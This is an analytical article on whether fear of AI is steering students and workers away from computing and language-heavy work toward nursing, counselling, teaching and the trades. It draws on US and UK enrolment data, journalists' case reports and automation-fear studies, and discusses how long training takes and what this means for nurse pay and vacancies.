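January is too early to rule out an inflow of disappointed office workers into nursing, because older people tend to apply late. Another 11,340 people applied to UK nursing courses between January and June 2025, and 13,020 did so in the same months of 2026, about 15% more. Across all subjects, the number of UK applicants aged 21 or over was 6.1% lower than a year earlier in January 2026, but 1.0% higher than a year earlier by June. Some of the late nursing applicants in 2026 may therefore be career changers, but too few to make nursing applications grow faster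 than university applications in general.

### Counselling, psychology and social work

Interest in becoming a psychotherapist is hard to measure because no single set of courses leads to the job. The US government's classification of degrees puts mental health counselling under health professions, school counselling under education, clinical psychology under psychology, and most social work under public administration. A rise in "health" enrolment includes some future therapists and misses others. In the UK, many counsellors train part-time on diplomas outside the university system that UCAS covers.

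Most US therapists need a master's degree. Enrolment in master's programmes across all subjects fell by 3.7% in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in health subjects, which include some counselling, rose by 2.0%. The Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects enrolment records from nearly all US colleges.

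Money is one likely reason for the overall decline. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that this was the first academic year with new caps on federal loans to graduate students. Most new graduate students can now borrow $20,500 a year, whereas before they could borrow the full cost of a course. For a future counsellor, who can expect median pay of about $59,000, needing a costly private loan may rule out the degree. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, told reporters that the data do not yet show whether the caps have affected enrolment.

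Graduate numbers were falling before the caps began. A National Science Foundation survey found that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, and the total number of graduate students in these fields fell from about 818,100 to 796,300 (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*). A drop in students from abroad explains part of the decline in graduate education. The Clearinghouse counted 4.3% fewer international graduate students in spring 2026 than a year earlier.

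UK applications for undergraduate psychology did not change enough to appear in Jordan and Grant's list of the five largest rises and five largest falls. An increase would have been weak evidence of interest in counselling careers anyway, because a psychology degree does not qualify graduates to treat patients and most go into other work. Applications in social sciences rose by 30,980, but that group combines social work with economics, politics and sociology.

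If fear of AI were leading large numbers of people to train as therapists, graduate health enrolment would probably have grown by more than 2%. A small inflow could easily go unnoticed in these figures, as could a small outflow of students put off by reading that chatbots can do therapy.

### Falling computing and rising health enrolment

Among US undergraduates, computing enrolment has fallen for three terms in a row while health enrolment has grown.

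| Term | Computer and information science | Health professions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −3.6% to −14.0%, depending on the type of programme | +2.0% to +11.2% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% at four-year colleges, −11.2% at two-year colleges | +6.0% to +7.1% |
| Fall 2026, preliminary | −12.4% at four-year colleges, −12.3% at two-year colleges, −10.4% in graduate programmes | +6.2%, +4.3% and +2.0% |

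More than a million undergraduates now study health subjects, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*. The fall 2025 figures are from the Clearinghouse's *Postsecondary Enrollment Rises as Academic Trends Shift*, and the spring figures are from its Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The newest figures cover only about 46% of institutions, which have nearly eight million students, and the Clearinghouse will replace them in January 2027.

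Total undergraduate enrolment grew by only 0.6% in fall 2026, so health subjects must have gained students while others lost them. The Clearinghouse's published totals do not follow individual students from one subject to another, so they cannot show whether people who would have become programmers are becoming nurses, and several details count against such a direct move.

Health enrolment was already in its second year of growth in fall 2025, when the Clearinghouse reported that computing enrolment had fallen after earlier growth, so students leaving computing cannot have started the rise in health. The health category also covers much more than nursing, including dental hygiene, medical assisting and laboratory work.

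Many students who avoid computer science seem to choose something close to it. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*, nearly 80,000 students had enrolled in data science and data analytics by fall 2025, though the official classification added these subjects only in 2020. Mechanical, electrical and civil engineering all grew by more than 10% that fall, while computer engineering shrank.

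UK applicants have made similar choices. Jordan and Grant list the subjects with the largest changes between 2025 and 2026.

| Subject group | Change in applications |
|---|---|
| Engineering and technology | +38,260 |
| Social sciences | +30,980 |
| Subjects allied to medicine, including nursing | +24,460 |
| Law | +15,340 |
| Medicine and dentistry | +14,220 |
| Design, creative and performing arts | −1,470 |
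| Languages and area studies | −4,010 |
| Computing | −10,210 |

The declines fit a fear of AI, because chatbots write code, translate and make pictures, but the growth in law does not. Exposure scores rank lawyers high, so applicants who were avoiding fields based on what AI can do would have avoided law too. They may instead have reacted to news about particular jobs, which has been worst for programmers. The table counts applications, and each person can send up to five, so it overstates the number of people involved.

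A large direct move from computing to nursing also looks unlikely. Most computing students are men and most nursing students are women, so such a move should have raised the number of male nursing applicants. In the UK that number fell by 8.5% in the year to January 2026, to 3,310, while the number of female applicants rose by 0.5%.

US students also lost interest in computing after the dot-com crash of 2000, and the number of bachelor's degrees in the subject fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009. Graduates had seen technology firms fail and had read that companies would move programming jobs to India. Much of that work stayed in the US, and enrolment later reached record levels.

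### Reasons for changing course

Journalists have found people who changed career because of AI, though few went into health care. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026), published by the education news site The Hechinger Report on September 30, describes Keon Davis, who was studying marketing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when ChatGPT appeared. During a summer internship, he saw that it could write the outreach emails and do the consumer research he was doing. This was one reason he joined Teach for America, a programme that places graduates in schools, a few months before he graduated in 2024.

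Yoder gives three sets of figures on people entering teaching and the skilled trades.

| Programme | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Teach for America, enrolment | +43% | 2022 to 2025 |
| Teachers of Tomorrow, applications | +30% | 2025 to 2026 |
| Registered apprenticeships, people aged 24 and under | +20% | 2022 to 2024 |

Teachers of Tomorrow trains people who already have a degree, often in another field, to teach. Its chief executive, Heath Morrison, told Yoder that many new participants feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs and thought teaching was less vulnerable. This is the most direct evidence of motive here, but it is a manager's impression of his organisation's recruits and doesn't include how many said so or what else they mentioned.

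The news site Chalkbeat reported in 2022 that Teach for America's incoming class was its smallest in at least 15 years, so the 43% growth starts from a very low base. Education Week's *Ed. Colleges Are Granting Fewer Degrees, Potentially Affecting the Teacher Pipeline* (2025) reports that education colleges are producing fewer teachers while more people than ever qualify through alternative programmes, often aimed at career changers. Some of the growth at Teachers of Tomorrow may therefore come from people who would otherwise have trained at education colleges, which would not increase the number of new teachers.

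In a Guardian article of November 6, 2026, Amelia Penniman interviewed Americans who had left white-collar careers because of AI. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, summarises three cases. Vanessa Hsia, 30, left public relations for a master's degree in comparative literature. A former advertising producer now acts and works as a barista. A software engineer joined the police in a large East Coast city. None of them chose nursing or therapy, and comparative literature and acting are also vulnerable to AI.

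Their reasons were mixed, too. Hsia also described burnout and an industry that preferred quantity to quality. The engineer complained that AI had made corporate work feel insecure and had taken much of the thinking and fun out of programming. Someone who leaves because AI has already made the work dull might have left even with a guaranteed job for life.

*The nurses who never thought they'd work in healthcare*, a CBS News report from September (Blackburn, 2026), describes career changers drawn to nursing because hospitals are short of nurses and hiring. That reason would apply with or without AI. Such articles also cannot show how common these moves are, because reporters look for people who fit the story.

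### Separating fear of AI from other causes

Yoder writes that researchers have little information on how many people are retraining because of AI. A student who gives up computing for nursing in 2026 might be reacting to forecasts about AI, to last year's computing graduates struggling to find work, or to nurses' pay. These reasons also overlap. Raymond and Dillon found that firms with GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior engineers, so a student who sees few openings may be responding to AI without fearing it.

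Enrolment can also grow for reasons other than AI. The headline of Michigan Public's report on the 1.0% rise in total US enrolment in fall 2025, *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), does not mention AI. Cheaper courses and short programmes that lead directly to a job would favour health subjects, particularly at community colleges.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh asked a representative sample of US workers how likely they thought they were to lose their job to robots or AI. Those who were more afraid were also more likely to say they intended to retrain or change occupation. Golin and Rauh then gave some of the workers information about the probability of job loss. The information made them more inclined to join a union, but it did not change their intention to learn new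 skills or switch occupation.

The two results may differ because workers who fear automation already dislike their jobs or have little security, and would be thinking of leaving anyway. The experiment removes such differences, and the link with retraining disappears. But a few lines of survey text are a weak stimulus compared with several years of headlines, and the study took place before ChatGPT.

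The other study, *This Time It's Different*, first released in 2023, looks at behaviour. Daniel Goller, Christian Gschwendt and Stefan Wolter examined how young people in Switzerland searched for apprenticeships, which most Swiss teenagers take instead of attending an academic school. Searches fell sharply after ChatGPT's release and stayed low, and they fell most for occupations that involve a lot of thinking and language. Pay and the Swiss job market did not change overnight in November 2022, so the timing of the fall is more convincing evidence of AI's influence than yearly enrolment figures can be.

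Even this study measures searches, and a teenager who looks at fewer adverts may still enter the same apprenticeship. ChatGPT also became available to everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group of Swiss teenagers to compare with. Researchers could run a stronger test by giving randomly chosen school leavers reliable information about AI and particular occupations, then checking which courses they entered a year later. They could also track applications to nursing and counselling.

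The evidence suggests that AI has put some young people off computing and language-heavy work. There is much less evidence that they have gone into care in large numbers. Nursing applications rose in the US after a two-year lull and barely kept up with other subjects in the UK, although fear of AI was growing in both countries.

### How long training takes

Any inflow caused by AI will take years to reach wards and clinics.

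| Route | Usual time before starting work as a nurse or therapist |
|---|---|
| US associate degree in nursing | 2 to 3 years |
| US bachelor's degree in nursing | 4 years |
| US accelerated nursing degree, for people who already have a degree | 12 to 18 months, after any missing science courses |
| UK nursing degree | 3 years |
| US counsellor | 2 to 3 years for a master's degree, then about 2 years of supervised work before independent practice |
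| US psychologist | 5 to 7 years for a doctorate, often followed by a supervised year |

A student who chose nursing because of ChatGPT and began a four-year degree in fall 2023 will graduate in spring 2027. People who made that choice therefore account for little of the growth in US health care employment since 2022, apart from those who took shorter routes. Most students in the record fall 2025 intake will graduate in 2029.

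The 19,830 additional students in fall 2025 equal about 0.6% of the 3.39 million registered nurses working in the US. Even if they all graduated in the same year, they would fill about a tenth of the 190,000 or more openings the government expected each year. In practice, they are spread over several years of study, and some will drop out.

### Effects on pay and vacancies

While hospitals are short of nurses, extra graduates fill vacancies and do not necessarily lower pay, though hospitals then have less reason to raise it or offer signing bonuses. Once every post is full, new graduates compete for jobs with one another and with experienced staff. If hospitals would employ 0.5% more nurses for each 1% fall in pay, a 0.6% increase in the number of nurses would then lower pay by about 1.2%, or roughly $1,100 a year on the median US nurse's salary.

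Pay adjusts less in the UK, where most nurses work for the NHS on national pay scales. When there are more applicants than funded posts, some qualified nurses are left unemployed. New nurses in England had this problem in 2025 and still had it in 2026. The Royal College of Nursing's *Nurses ‘stacking shelves’ as graduates blocked* (2026) reports that new graduates could not apply for at least a third of entry-level nursing jobs in England in July 2026, and that some people who qualified in 2024 were still looking for a post. In a letter, the union's student committee asks employers to stop requiring experience for entry-grade jobs (Royal College of Nursing).

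Wales has a similar gap. According to Nation.Cymru's *RCN urges government to guarantee jobs for newly qualified nurses in Wales* (2026), the Welsh NHS announced 809 posts for 2026 graduates, enough for 69% of them. That implies about 1,170 graduates, about 360 of them without a guaranteed NHS job.

As in 2025, the causes have little to do with AI. Ball's *Where are the jobs for newly registered nurses?* (2026) points out that few NHS employers are recruiting new graduates, although many wards are short of nurses. RCNi's *Newly registered nurses who can’t get jobs* attributes the lack of jobs to recruitment freezes and role substitution, in which employers give part of a nurse's work to less qualified staff.

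The long delay between choosing a course and starting work also contributes. The economist Richard Freeman described this pattern among US engineers in the 1970s and called it a *cobweb*. A shortage attracts students, who graduate a few years later, when the shortage may have ended. The resulting surplus puts the next students off, creating another shortage. English universities accepted 17,140 UK residents for nursing in 2021, at the height of public enthusiasm, and most of them qualified in 2024, when hospitals were cutting recruitment. Smaller intakes will qualify from 2026, but graduates still struggle to find work, so tight budgets must be a large part of the problem.

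If many people enter nursing to escape AI, they could cause the same pattern. Those who start in 2026 will look for work in 2029 in England and from about 2030 in the US, and their job prospects will depend on how much governments and insurers are spending on care by then. Some may never finish. The Royal College of Nursing's *Slight rise in student applications overshadowed by crisis in nursing education* (2026) reports an average drop-out rate of 21% and says that universities may close courses because public funding for them is being cut.

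Future therapists are taking a longer-term risk. Someone who left marketing for a master's in counselling in fall 2026 will probably not be able to practise independently until 2030 or 2031, by which time chatbots will have had another four or five years to improve.
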